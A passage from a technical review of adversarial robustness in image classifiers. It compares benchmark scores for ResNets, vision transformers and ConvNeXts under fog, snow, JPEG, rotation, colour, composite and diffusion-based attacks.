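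The fog attack creates haze with the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way to draw clouds and terrain in computer graphics. It starts with a coarse grid of values, fills in each midpoint with the average of its neighbours plus an offset, and repeats this at finer scales. The offsets are normally random, but the attack searches for values that put the thick and thin patches of haze where they do the most harm.

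The Snow attack starts with a grid in which only a few cells are non-zero. A convolutional filter spreads each of these cells into a snowflake, and the attack adjusts their values to make individual flakes stronger or weaker. The Gabor attack also starts with a sparse grid, but it replaces the flakes with Gabor kernels, which are patches of parallel stripes that fade towards their edges, to create a rippling texture over the picture.

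JPEG compression describes each small block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds their coefficients. The JPEG attack changes the rounded coefficients within an ℓ∞ bound and converts the result back to pixels, so it is the closest of the five to an ordinary norm-bounded attack.

The 2023 version has nineteen attacks, but its score counts only eight: Elastic, Snow, Gabor, JPEG, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel. Wood overlays distorted rings like those in timber. Glitch turns the image greyer, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar. Kaleidoscope overlays randomly coloured polygons, then optimises their colours and the brightness of their borders. Pixel averages the colour within square blocks, as in a low-resolution picture. Fog is among the eleven attacks that aren't counted, so the 2023 scores don't measure robustness to optimised fog.

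Most of the damage comes from using gradients to optimise the distortions. In one comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, average accuracy was still 74.1% after a random search with 1,000 tries per image, but a gradient-based search cut it to 7.2%.

### UAR and mUAR, the scores of the 2019 version

Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) compares a model with defences that knew the attack in advance. For an attack A of size ε, ATA(A, ε) is the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues reached with any model adversarially trained on A itself. They chose six sizes for each attack so that the ATA values would roughly follow those for ℓ∞ changes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 brightness levels. The UAR of a model M, in per cent, is

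UAR(A, M) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

where Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack. A score near 100 means that the model does about as well as one trained on that attack. The summary score, mUAR, is the mean over the six held-out attacks:

mUAR(M) = [UAR(ℓ1, M) + UAR(Elastic, M) + UAR(JPEG, M) + UAR(Fog, M) + UAR(Snow, M) + UAR(Gabor, M)] / 6

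The ATA values on ImageNet-100, in per cent, are as follows.

| Attack | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 84.4 | 82.7 | 76.3 | 68.9 | 56.4 | 36.1 | 404.8 |
| Elastic | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
| JPEG | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 | 356.2 |
| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 449.6 |
| Snow | 84.0 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 41.2 | 409.1 |
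| Gabor | 84.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 14.6 | 369.1 |

Suppose a model never trained on fog has accuracies of 80, 70, 45, 15, 5 and 2% at the six fog sizes. These add up to 217, so its UAR against Fog is 100 × 217 / 449.6, or about 48. The model does nearly half as well as the fog-trained defences overall, but it misclassifies almost every image at the two largest sizes.

Small distortion sizes contribute most of the UAR total, which makes the score less useful for measuring robustness to large distortions. A model that matched the ATA values at the four smallest JPEG sizes and got every image wrong at the two largest would still score 90. Judging resistance to heavy distortion therefore requires the six individual accuracies as well as the UAR score.

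### What ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training did for the ResNets

A standard ResNet-50 has an mUAR of 14.0. Adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes with a radius of 4 to 8 brightness levels raises this to about 42, and training against ℓ2 changes raises it to 50.7. Training on small changes therefore helps a good deal against unseen attacks, but brings the model only about halfway to the robustness of a defence trained on each attack.

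A larger training radius does not always help. At an ℓ∞ radius of 32 levels, mUAR falls from its peak to 31.8, even though the model's ℓ∞ robustness is roughly double that of a model trained at a radius of 1. Measuring only ℓ∞ robustness would miss this decline. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), gives a similar example in which ℓ∞ training at first raises robustness to both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. With further hardening, robustness to ℓ1 falls while robustness to ℓ∞ stays about the same.

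Part of the decline may come from lower clean accuracy. A model that misclassifies more undistorted images starts from a lower accuracy, which reduces its score at the small attack sizes that contribute most of its UAR. The mUAR figures alone cannot distinguish this effect from a real loss of resistance to the distortions.

Results also differed between attacks. Kang and colleagues achieved a high UAR against Fog only by training on Fog. According to the ATA values, a fog-trained ResNet-50 still classified 64.7% of the images correctly at the largest distortion size. Enough of the picture therefore remained visible for a network of the same design to recognise it, but norm-bounded training had not enabled the other models to do so.

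Kang and colleagues also found that adversarially trained models' scores against different norm-bounded attacks were highly correlated, so adding a second norm to an evaluation brought little new information. Fog, Gabor and Snow scores were also correlated, although the images look different, so a long list of attacks can be less varied than it appears. Elastic and Fog had low correlations with the norm-bounded attacks and with each other.

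### What the 2023 version found for transformers and ConvNeXts

The 2023 score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2), is simpler. It is the plain average of a model's accuracies under the eight counted attacks:

UA2(f) = (1/8) Σ Acc(A, ε_A, f)

UA2 is a model's average accuracy across the eight attacks, with no comparison to a defence trained on the attack. Each attack has a low, a medium and a high strength, and UA2 without a qualifier refers to medium. For the adversarially trained ViT-B in the table below, the eight accuracies add up to 206.5, and dividing by eight gives a UA2 of 25.8.

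Only the first two models in the table were adversarially trained, at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. ConvNeXt-V2 adds a new normalisation layer and self-supervised pre-training (learning from images without labels) to ConvNeXt. DINOv2 is a ViT with self-supervised pre-training on a much larger scale. All figures are percentages. The ℓ∞ row gives accuracy under an ordinary PGD attack at 4/255.

| Test | ViT-B, ℓ∞-trained | ConvNeXt-B, ℓ∞-trained | ConvNeXt-V2-L | ConvNeXt-V2-H | Swin-B | DINOv2 ViT-L |
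|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.8 | 76.1 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 86.1 |
| ℓ∞ | 57.1 | 58.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.3 |
| JPEG | 52.6 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | 26.3 | 23.8 | 39.1 | 42.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 47.2 | 47.9 | 34.4 | 21.2 | 24.6 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 13.8 | 12.9 | 21.4 | 23.8 | 16.2 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 8.1 | 2.5 | 16.1 | 24.3 | 6.0 | 46.2 |
| Pixel | 11.9 | 9.7 | 15.5 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 17.2 |
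| Snow | 27.1 | 30.2 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | 19.5 | 12.8 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 32.0 | 29.9 |
| UA2 | 25.8 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 17.7 | 15.2 | 27.7 |

The adversarially trained models do best on JPEG, Wood and Snow. They do worse than all four other models on Elastic and Glitch, and both classify fewer than one image in ten correctly under Kaleidoscope. Whether their robustness extends to large distortions therefore depends on the distortion. It clearly extends to optimised snow, though to a limited degree, but a large standard model is the better choice for warping.

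Comparing these columns does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the standard models differ in size, design and data. The closest baseline is a standard ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters, for which Kaufmann and colleagues report 83.8% accuracy on clean images and a UA2 of 9.7. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B scores 76.1% and 22.3. Adversarial training thus appears to have more than doubled UA2 but lowered clean accuracy by nearly eight points.

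The JPEG attack accounts for a good part of that gain. The standard ConvNeXts and Swin in the table all score zero on it. If the 89-million-parameter ConvNeXt also scores zero, its average over the other seven attacks is about 11%, compared with 20% for the adversarially trained model. That benefit is still substantial, but smaller than the gap between the headline scores. On the same seven attacks, the standard ConvNeXt-V2-L averages 21.9%, about the same as the adversarially trained ViT-B at 22.0%.

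The two adversarially trained models have almost the same clean and ℓ∞ accuracy, but the ViT scores 3.5 points higher on UA2. Half of that lead comes from JPEG, and most of the rest from Gabor and Kaleidoscope. This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' base-size models, where the ViT also kept more accuracy than the ConvNeXt under norms not used in training. However, one model of each type is weak evidence for a difference between architectures, and the ConvNeXt does better on Snow.

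### How UA2 relates to norm-bounded robustness

Among adversarially trained models, those with higher norm-bounded robustness tend to have higher UA2. The relationship is much weaker across all models, since several standard models score well on UA2 with no ℓ∞ robustness. For example, a standard Swin-L has a UA2 of 16.2, compared with 10.0 for a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

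Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training as a baseline, because it raises a ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6 to 13.9, while ℓ∞ training raises it only to 10.0. The scores on individual attacks weaken this argument. Under JPEG, the ℓ2-trained model has 39.7% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained model has 6.9%. That difference contributes 4.1 points of UA2, more than the whole gap between the models. Averaged over the other seven attacks, the ℓ∞-trained model is marginally ahead, at 10.4% to 10.2%. The choice of norm therefore hardly affected UA2, which excludes fog, except through JPEG, an attack that resembles a norm-bounded change. The ℓ2 advantage in mUAR could have a similar source, because that score also includes JPEG and an ℓ1 attack.

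The 2023 results neither confirm nor contradict the harm that Kang and colleagues found at large radii in 2019, because Kaufmann and colleagues report no ImageNet model trained at 16/255 or 32/255, where that decline would show. At smaller radii, a ResNet-50's UA2 rises from 7.9 to 10.0 as the ℓ∞ training radius increases from 4/255 to 8/255.

### What pre-training and augmentation add

Standard ConvNeXts have become more resistant to these attacks without adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues compare the original ConvNeXt with ConvNeXt-V2 at three sizes.

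| Parameters | ConvNeXt, clean | ConvNeXt, UA2 | ConvNeXt-V2, clean | ConvNeXt-V2, UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 28 million | 82.1 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 9.8 |
| 89 million | 83.8 | 9.7 | 84.9 | 14.9 |
| 198 million | 84.3 | 10.6 | 85.8 | 19.1 |

The V2 models gain between 4.7 and 8.5 points, while their clean accuracy rises by at most 1.5. Kaufmann and colleagues credit the combination of pre-training and the new normalisation layer, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. More labelled data seems to matter less. ConvNeXt-V2-L, with 198 million parameters, scores 19.1, and 19.2 when it is also trained on ImageNet's larger collection. Larger models do better up to a point, but the huge V2 model scores 17.7, below the large one.

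DINOv2 has the highest UA2 in the main results, but that score is probably too high. Under ordinary PGD, its accuracy is 16.7%, 15.3% and 14.4% at ℓ∞ radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. When accuracy barely falls as the radius quadruples, the attack is usually failing to find errors. When Kaufmann and colleagues used two stronger attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy dropped to zero at all three radii. The same attacks lowered an adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4/255. Every attack in UA2 relies on PGD, so DINOv2 may have a similar weakness to warping or snow, but nobody has measured how far its score would fall if those distortions were optimised better.

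Augmentation helps when it resembles the attacks in some way, but the gains are uneven. CutMix raises a ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6 to 6.1. Against the Elastic attack, it raises accuracy from 4.4% to 17.9%, more than either ℓ∞ or ℓ2 adversarial training achieves with the same architecture. Moex, which mixes statistics of the network's internal features between images, brings a similar overall gain. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods developed for random corruptions, gives a UA2 of only 1.8.

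These gains can add to those from adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training at 4/255 with PixMix, which mixes training images with fractals and other complex pictures. On CIFAR-10 (32×32 images in ten classes), UA2 rose from 37.3 to 45.1 and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. The models were older convolutional networks, so it is unclear whether a ViT or ConvNeXt on ImageNet would gain as much.

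### Random settings reverse the ranking

Adversarial training helps most when an attacker optimises the distortion against the model. When the distortion's settings are random, adversarial training can make a model perform worse. Kaufmann and colleagues compared six ResNet-50s on their own attacks and on ImageNet-C, a test of random corruptions such as fog, snow and blur. ImageNet-C scores are relative errors, so lower is better.

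| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet-C error | Accuracy, random settings | UA2, optimised settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| MixUp | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 radius 5 | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |

The adversarially trained models rank last on ImageNet-C and against attacks with random settings, but first against optimised attacks. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist a determined attacker, as is a good UA2 score that it will be reliable in ordinary bad weather.

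An experiment on 1,000 images shows the same pattern for newer architectures. It includes both random settings and settings optimised on a standard ResNet-50 and transferred to the other models, as a black-box attacker might do. The figures are percentages averaged over the eight attacks.

| Model | Clean | Random settings | Optimised on a ResNet-50 | Optimised on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
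| Swin-S, ℓ∞-trained | 71.1 | 58.2 | 50.4 | 21.4 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T, standard | 82.1 | 74.7 | 67.7 | 12.2 |
| ViT-S, standard | 78.5 | 69.2 | 60.0 | 6.5 |

Scores in the last column are comparable only with each other. The standard ResNet-50 scores 13.2 here under attacks optimised on itself but 1.6 in the main results, so the two sets of results probably use different attack settings.

Much of the adversarially trained Swin's disadvantage under random settings comes from Kaleidoscope, which overlays randomly coloured polygons on the image. Even without optimisation, the polygons reduce its accuracy from 71.1% to 10.2%, while two smaller standard models, ConvNeXt-V2-T and ViT-S, still reach 60.7% and 47.7%. The comparison doesn't show whether adversarial training caused this weakness, because it doesn't include a standard Swin-S trained on the same data.

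### Do people still see the original object?

All these scores are valid only if the original label is still correct after the attack. Kaufmann and colleagues checked this at medium strength by asking people to label images from 200 ImageNet classes. Four people labelled each image from a list, which included an option for images that were too corrupted, and the majority answer counted. The majority answer was correct for 95.4% of the clean images and 91.2% of the attacked ones. Accuracy was between 90.0% and 93.4% for seven of the eight attacks, but only 80.2% for Glitch, where 16.0% of images were marked as corrupted or ambiguous.

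A model with a UA2 of 26 therefore fails on many images that people can read. But the two numbers measure different tasks, because the people chose from a short list and the models from 1,000 classes. The comparison also depends on which model was attacked to make the images. OpenAI points out that an attack allowed a large distortion uses all of it only against a strong defence, because a weak model fails at a smaller one. Kaufmann and colleagues do not name the model they attacked to make the rated images. If it was a standard model, the images that defeated the adversarially trained models may be harder for people than the ratings indicate.

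No such study covers the high strengths, which double the limits for Elastic, JPEG, Wood and Pixel, or the eleven attacks outside UA2. One of those attacks, Mix, can change the correct label. It blends the image, pixel by pixel, with a picture from another class, and its high setting allows four times the medium amount. If enough of the second picture shows through, a model that names the second object is correct.

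For the 2019 version, OpenAI describes a less formal check, in which the researchers looked at increasingly distorted images and kept the largest range in which they could still recognise the object. The ATA values offer some independent support for part of that range. At the largest sizes, models trained on the attack kept 64.7% accuracy under Fog and 41.2% under Snow, so many of those images still contained enough information to identify the class. Under JPEG, accuracy was 1.1%, about chance for 100 classes. People may still recognise those images, but the evidence for that is the researchers' own inspection.

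## Does it extend to rotations, colour changes and generated images?

Adversarial training within an ℓ∞ bound gives convolutional networks little protection against rotation and can make them more vulnerable to colour changes. Most of this evidence comes from ResNets and smaller networks. For transformers and ConvNeXts, the clearest evidence concerns generated images, which adversarially trained models often classify differently from how people do.

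### Rotation and translation

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its width and height. This attack has only three settings, one angle and two offsets, whereas the Elastic attack in ImageNet-UA moves every pixel separately. Because there are so few settings, the researchers could test every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal offsets and five vertical offsets, which makes 775 versions of each image. They counted the model as correct on an image only if it labelled all 775 versions correctly.

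The figures below are accuracies in per cent. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Data and network | Training | Clean | Random setting | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | Standard | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 |
| | ℓ∞ adversarial | 98.7 | 88.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| | ℓ∞ adversarial | 80.2 | 58.3 | 6.0 |
| | Random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
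| | Worst of 10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| | Random rotations and shifts | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| | Worst of 10 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

ℓ∞ training made the digit classifier much worse under the grid search and the CIFAR-10 ResNet slightly better, though 6% accuracy is of no practical use. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent. Combining the two attacks supports this, since the accuracy lost to an ℓ∞ attack and the accuracy lost to rotation roughly add up. They did not test an ℓ∞-trained model on ImageNet.

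Rotating an image cuts off its corners, but this cropping does not explain the errors. A standard ResNet-50 trained on images placed on a larger black canvas, so that nothing fell outside the frame, still dropped from 73.6% to 15.4% accuracy when the images were rotated.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the search method. On the standard ImageNet model, 200 steps of PGD left 63.1% accuracy, ten random guesses left 47.8%, and the full grid left 31.4%. The loss has many small peaks across angles, and PGD gets stuck on one because it follows the gradient. On CIFAR-10, PGD also gives the wrong ranking. It left the standard ResNet with 62.7% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one with 33.2%, but the ℓ∞-trained model is slightly ahead under grid search.

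Training on the worst of several random settings works much better than ordinary random augmentation. For each training image, the program draws ten random combinations of angle and offset, runs the model on all ten, and trains on the version with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as standard training. On ImageNet, worst-of-ten training raised accuracy under the grid search by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy, while random augmentation added less than two points and lowered clean accuracy by ten.

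Voting at test time also helps. The model labels several slightly rotated and shifted copies of the input and returns the most common label. This raised the standard ResNet-50's accuracy under the grid search from 31.4% to 40.2%, and combining voting with worst-of-10 training brought it to 56%. These gains are for a distortion seen in training, and they do not cover changes of viewpoint, because rotating a photograph in its own plane never shows another side of the object.

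### Do spatial and norm-bounded robustness conflict?

Robustness to small ℓ∞ changes can conflict with robustness to shifts. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that no model can have both in one simple two-class problem. Each input has one strong feature, which nearly determines the label, and many weak ones. A model that relies on the strong feature resists small ℓ∞ changes, but a shift can move that feature to another position and hide it among the weak ones. A model can resist shifts by ignoring every position the strong feature could occupy, but it then depends on weak features that an ℓ∞ attack can reverse all at once.

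Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, prove a related result for random rotations. In their problem, one feature matches the label with probability p and stays in place when the input rotates. The other features carry a faint pattern that rotation rearranges. If a classifier's accuracy on rotated inputs is at least 1 − η, then its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack is at most

1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p

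How strict this limit is depends on p. If a classifier is 97% accurate on rotated inputs, its accuracy under attack cannot exceed 35% when p = 0.6, or 89% when p = 0.9. In the second case, a classifier that used only the reliable feature would score 90% on both tests. The proof therefore shows a serious conflict only where no single feature is reliable, and it is hard to say whether that is true of photographs.

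Their experiments test this more directly on one convolutional network, a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table gives accuracy on images rotated by a random angle of up to 180° in either direction. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Random rotations | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
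| Rotations, then ℓ∞ adversarial | 81.0 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial, then rotations | 85.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Both at once | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Rotations, then the CuSP curriculum | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

ℓ∞ training alone left accuracy under rotation almost unchanged. The cost appears when a model has to learn both. Training on rotated images with an ℓ∞ attack on top lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points, compared with ℓ∞ training alone, and clean accuracy by more than 25. Training in two stages failed because the model forgot whatever it had learned in the first.

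CuSP, the curriculum that Kamath and colleagues propose, increases the range of rotation and the ℓ∞ radius each time the learning rate drops. Here the range goes from 120° to 150° to 180°, and the radius from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. This works better than training on both at full strength from the start, but still falls well short of what each method achieves alone.

Kamath and colleagues also report that spatial robustness falls steadily as the ℓ∞ training radius grows, in ResNets and a WideResNet as well as VGG16. They mostly measure how often a prediction stays the same after rotation, whether or not it was right. But the nearly equal accuracies of the standard and ℓ∞-trained VGG16 suggest that the practical loss can be small.

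Conversely, building tolerance of shifts into a network can make it easier to attack, as Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) show in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*. If pixels that leave one edge of an image re-enter at the opposite edge, a linear classifier that gives the same answer for every shift must weight all pixels equally. It can therefore use only the image's average value, which leaves a narrow margin between the classes. Singla and colleagues prove that some simple neural networks end up with similar decision boundaries.

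All these networks are convolutional or simpler. A vision transformer's tolerance of shifts comes only from its patches and training, so the conflict could well be larger or smaller in transformers.

### Hue and saturation

Colour attacks rely on people's ability to recognise most objects by shape. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, describe each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid it is) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). Their attack adds one number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation, and leaves the value unchanged. This changes the colours of the whole picture but keeps the shapes and most of the shading.

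Moving the hue of a red pixel with red, green and blue values of (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) a third of the way round the colour wheel turns it green, with values of (0.2, 0.8, 0.2). This changes two of the three values by 0.6, or 153 levels out of 255, whereas ℓ∞ adversarial training on ImageNet normally allows each value to change by at most four levels.

The search draws a random hue shift from the whole colour wheel and a random saturation shift from a narrow range, recolours the image and checks whether the model still classifies it correctly. If so, the search widens the saturation range slightly and tries again, up to 1,000 times. Starting from a narrow range favours images that stay close to their original vividness.

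Recolouring the images lowered a standard VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%. An ℓ∞-trained convolutional network did hardly better, dropping from 87.3% to 8.4%. A VGG16 trained on randomly recoloured images kept 69.1%, so the distorted images still contained enough information to identify most of the objects. Hosseini and Poovendran judged by eye that the objects remained recognisable. This seems fair for classes such as ship and truck, but less so for ImageNet, which has many bird species that differ mainly in colour.

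The hue and saturation shift appears much weaker on ImageNet. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran it and two newer colour attacks against an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. The shift succeeded on only 14.2% of the images. This may be partly because they used 2,966 photographs that the model had classified correctly with high confidence, which makes any attack harder. They also took each attack's settings from earlier work, so the search budgets may differ.

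Recolouring parts of the picture separately does more damage. One of the newer attacks, cAdv from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), feeds altered colour hints to a network that colours grey images. This produces smooth patches of new colour that follow the edges of objects. It succeeded on 30.8% of the SCOOTER images. The other, Natural Color Fool, paints each region with colours that are common for that kind of region in a collection of scenes, and it succeeded on 92.2%. Adversarial training at 4/255 therefore provides almost no defence against Natural Color Fool, the strongest of the three attacks, even on images that were easy for the model.

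Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate whether images looked modified or real, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Images altered by Natural Color Fool averaged −1.69, so people noticed the changes easily. The ratings do not measure whether people would still have given the images their original labels.

### Composite attacks

Real pictures often differ in several ways at once. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) combines up to six changes: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and an ordinary ℓ∞ perturbation. The attack uses PGD to search for the most harmful settings for each change within fixed limits.

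The order of the changes matters too. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.4, the brightness change adds 0.2 and the contrast change multiplies by 1.5. Applying the brightness change first gives (0.4 + 0.2) × 1.5 = 0.9, while applying the contrast change first gives 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.2 = 0.8. Six changes can be applied in 720 orders, which is too many to try on every image.

The attack therefore learns the order. It keeps a six-by-six table of weights, with a row for each place in the sequence and a column for each change. At each place, it applies all six changes separately and blends the results according to the weights, so the loss on the final blend has a gradient with respect to the table. It adjusts the weights to raise the loss, rescales them so that every row and column sums to 1, and then picks the best one-to-one assignment of changes to places. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 kept 31.2%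 accuracy when the five changes other than ℓ∞ came in random order, and 20.6% when the attack chose the order.

The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four ResNet-50s on ImageNet as the attack gains components. GAT stands for generalised adversarial training, the defence that Hsiung and colleagues designed to match the attack.

| Attack | Standard | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ∞-trained, faster method | GAT |
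|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 76.1 | 62.4 | 53.8 | 60.0 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 51.0 |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8 | 33.9 | 23.9 | 48.2 |
| The same with rotation and brightness | 25.8 | 14.4 | 7.0 | 42.2 |
| The same with contrast | 21.1 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 38.9 |
| The same with ℓ∞ | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 11.8 |

Both ℓ∞-trained models do worse than the standard one until the attack includes the ℓ∞ perturbation. Their lower clean accuracy explains only part of the gap, since under the five-part attack the standard model keeps 28% of its clean accuracy and the better ℓ∞-trained model keeps 14%. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, where a standard ResNet-50 scores 44.2% and an ℓ∞-trained one 21.3%. A standard WideResNet-34 scores 29.9% and an ℓ∞-trained one about 8%.

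This is stronger evidence of harm than the rotation results, where ℓ∞ training made little difference on photographs. The colour changes probably account for much of the gap, which is already 13 points under hue changes alone, although the gap on clean images is at least as wide. The rotation part of the attack is probably weak, because it uses the kind of gradient search that missed most of the harmful angles in Engstrom and colleagues' tests. Every accuracy in the table that involves rotation may therefore be too high.

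### Generalised adversarial training

GAT replaces the ℓ∞ attack in adversarial training with the composite attack, using seven gradient steps for each component. Hsiung and colleagues started from an ℓ∞-trained model because training from random weights was unstable. For ImageNet, they applied the changes in random order to save time and trained for about three days on 64 V100 GPUs.

The gain is large when the attack consists of distortions used in training. Under the five-part attack, GAT reaches 38.9% accuracy, compared with 9.0% for the better ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50, and its clean accuracy is only 2.4 points lower. Against hue changes alone, GAT matches the standard model, although its clean accuracy is 16 points lower. When the attack also includes the ℓ∞ perturbation, GAT still misclassifies nearly nine in ten images.

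These results show that a ResNet-50 can learn to resist several large distortions together, which training on small distortions did not achieve. They do not test unseen attacks, because GAT trained the model on all six components.

Hsiung and colleagues also offer CAR-BEN, an online benchmark for composite attacks. They wanted one because leaderboards based on norm-bounded attacks may rank models in the wrong order. Among the ten best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, they found correlations of only 0.36 and 0.38 between the AutoAttack ranking and the rankings under composite attacks. With ten models, correlations of that size are too uncertain to show whether the rankings are related.

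### How to steer a diffusion model

A generative model can change pose, background, texture and lighting together, without anyone writing a program for each change. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little at each of many steps, guided by a text prompt or class name. Many diffusion models work on a latent, a compressed code for the picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

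To attack a classifier, the attacker also alters the picture while the diffusion model is generating it. Suppose the prompt is for a goldfinch and the attacker wants the classifier to label the picture "hermit crab". At each step, the diffusion model moves the partial picture towards a plausible goldfinch, and the attacker then uses the gradient of the classifier's loss to adjust it towards the wrong label. If the adjustment is too weak, the classifier still labels the picture correctly, but an adjustment that is too strong can distort the bird.

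An attack on an existing photograph also has to keep the content of the original. One of the methods in SCOOTER, AdvPP, writes the goal as a product of two probabilities:

p_adv(x) = p_vic(x | y_target) · p_dis(x | x_original)

The first factor is high when the classifier gives image x the wrong label the attacker wants. The second is high when a generative model trained on meaning-preserving changes assigns x a high probability as a variant of the original. The factors are multiplied, so an image is a likely result only if both are reasonably high.

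The other two methods search the latent directly. DiffAttack changes the latent while holding the diffusion model's attention maps steady, which helps keep the scene's layout. ACA finds a latent that reproduces the photograph, then moves it in directions that raise the classifier's loss. Computing the gradient through every denoising step would take a lot of computation, so ACA approximates it.

Against the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50, DiffAttack succeeded on 45.2% of the images, ACA on 42.8% and AdvPP on 8.1%. Fazlija and colleagues report no matching rates for a standard ResNet-50, so the results don't show how much adversarial training helped. The researchers describe ACA's outputs as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in abstract form. Some of these images may no longer fit their original labels, so some of ACA's successes may not be real errors.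 AdvPP's changes were the hardest for people to notice, with an average rating of −0.52, and they were also the least effective.

### Robust transformers and ConvNeXts on generated images

Reznik and colleagues tested newer architectures and had people supply the labels. The classifiers were a ViT-B/16, a Swin-L, a ConvNeXt-L and a ResNet-101, all adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The study used BigGAN, an older type of image generator that works in a single pass from a list of random numbers and a class setting, so it does not test diffusion attacks.

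Instead of altering a photograph, they searched for pictures on which two of the models disagreed. They assigned one class to each model, such as lion to the ViT and race car to the ConvNeXt, and minimised

L = −log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

where f₁(A | x) is the probability that the first model gives to its class A, and f₂(B | x) is the second model's probability for its class B. The search varied 130 numbers, of which 128 were BigGAN's random input and two set the mixture of the two classes. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 candidates at a time, kept what worked and repeated this for up to 500 rounds. Because the method needs no gradients, a model cannot appear robust merely by having unhelpful ones.

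The result was 1,008 pictures covering eight classes. Sixty people took part, with ten judging each picture by choosing between its two assigned classes. A person's answer matched the majority of the other nine about 86% of the time, so most pictures had a fairly clear label for people.

The models agreed with people at about chance level on pictures designed to make two of them give opposite answers: 51.3% for the ResNet-101, 50.8% for the ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for the Swin-L and 48.6% for the ViT-B. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two models agrees with whichever class a person chooses. Individual models could still have scored higher or lower, but none stood out. If one had drawn its class boundaries where people do, it would have scored about 86% and the others would have scored below half.

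Seventeen other adversarially trained models, including Swins, ConvNeXts and ViTs, give a fairer measure because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, and the best reached 73.2%. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so on average the models' agreement with people was a little over half as far above chance as people's agreement with each other.

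Across the 17 models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between ℓ∞ robustness, measured as accuracy under a PGD attack, and agreement with the participants. The ResNet-101 was the least robust of the original four models under AutoAttack, but on images made to fool other models it agreed with people significantly more often than the ViT-B and the Swin-L did.

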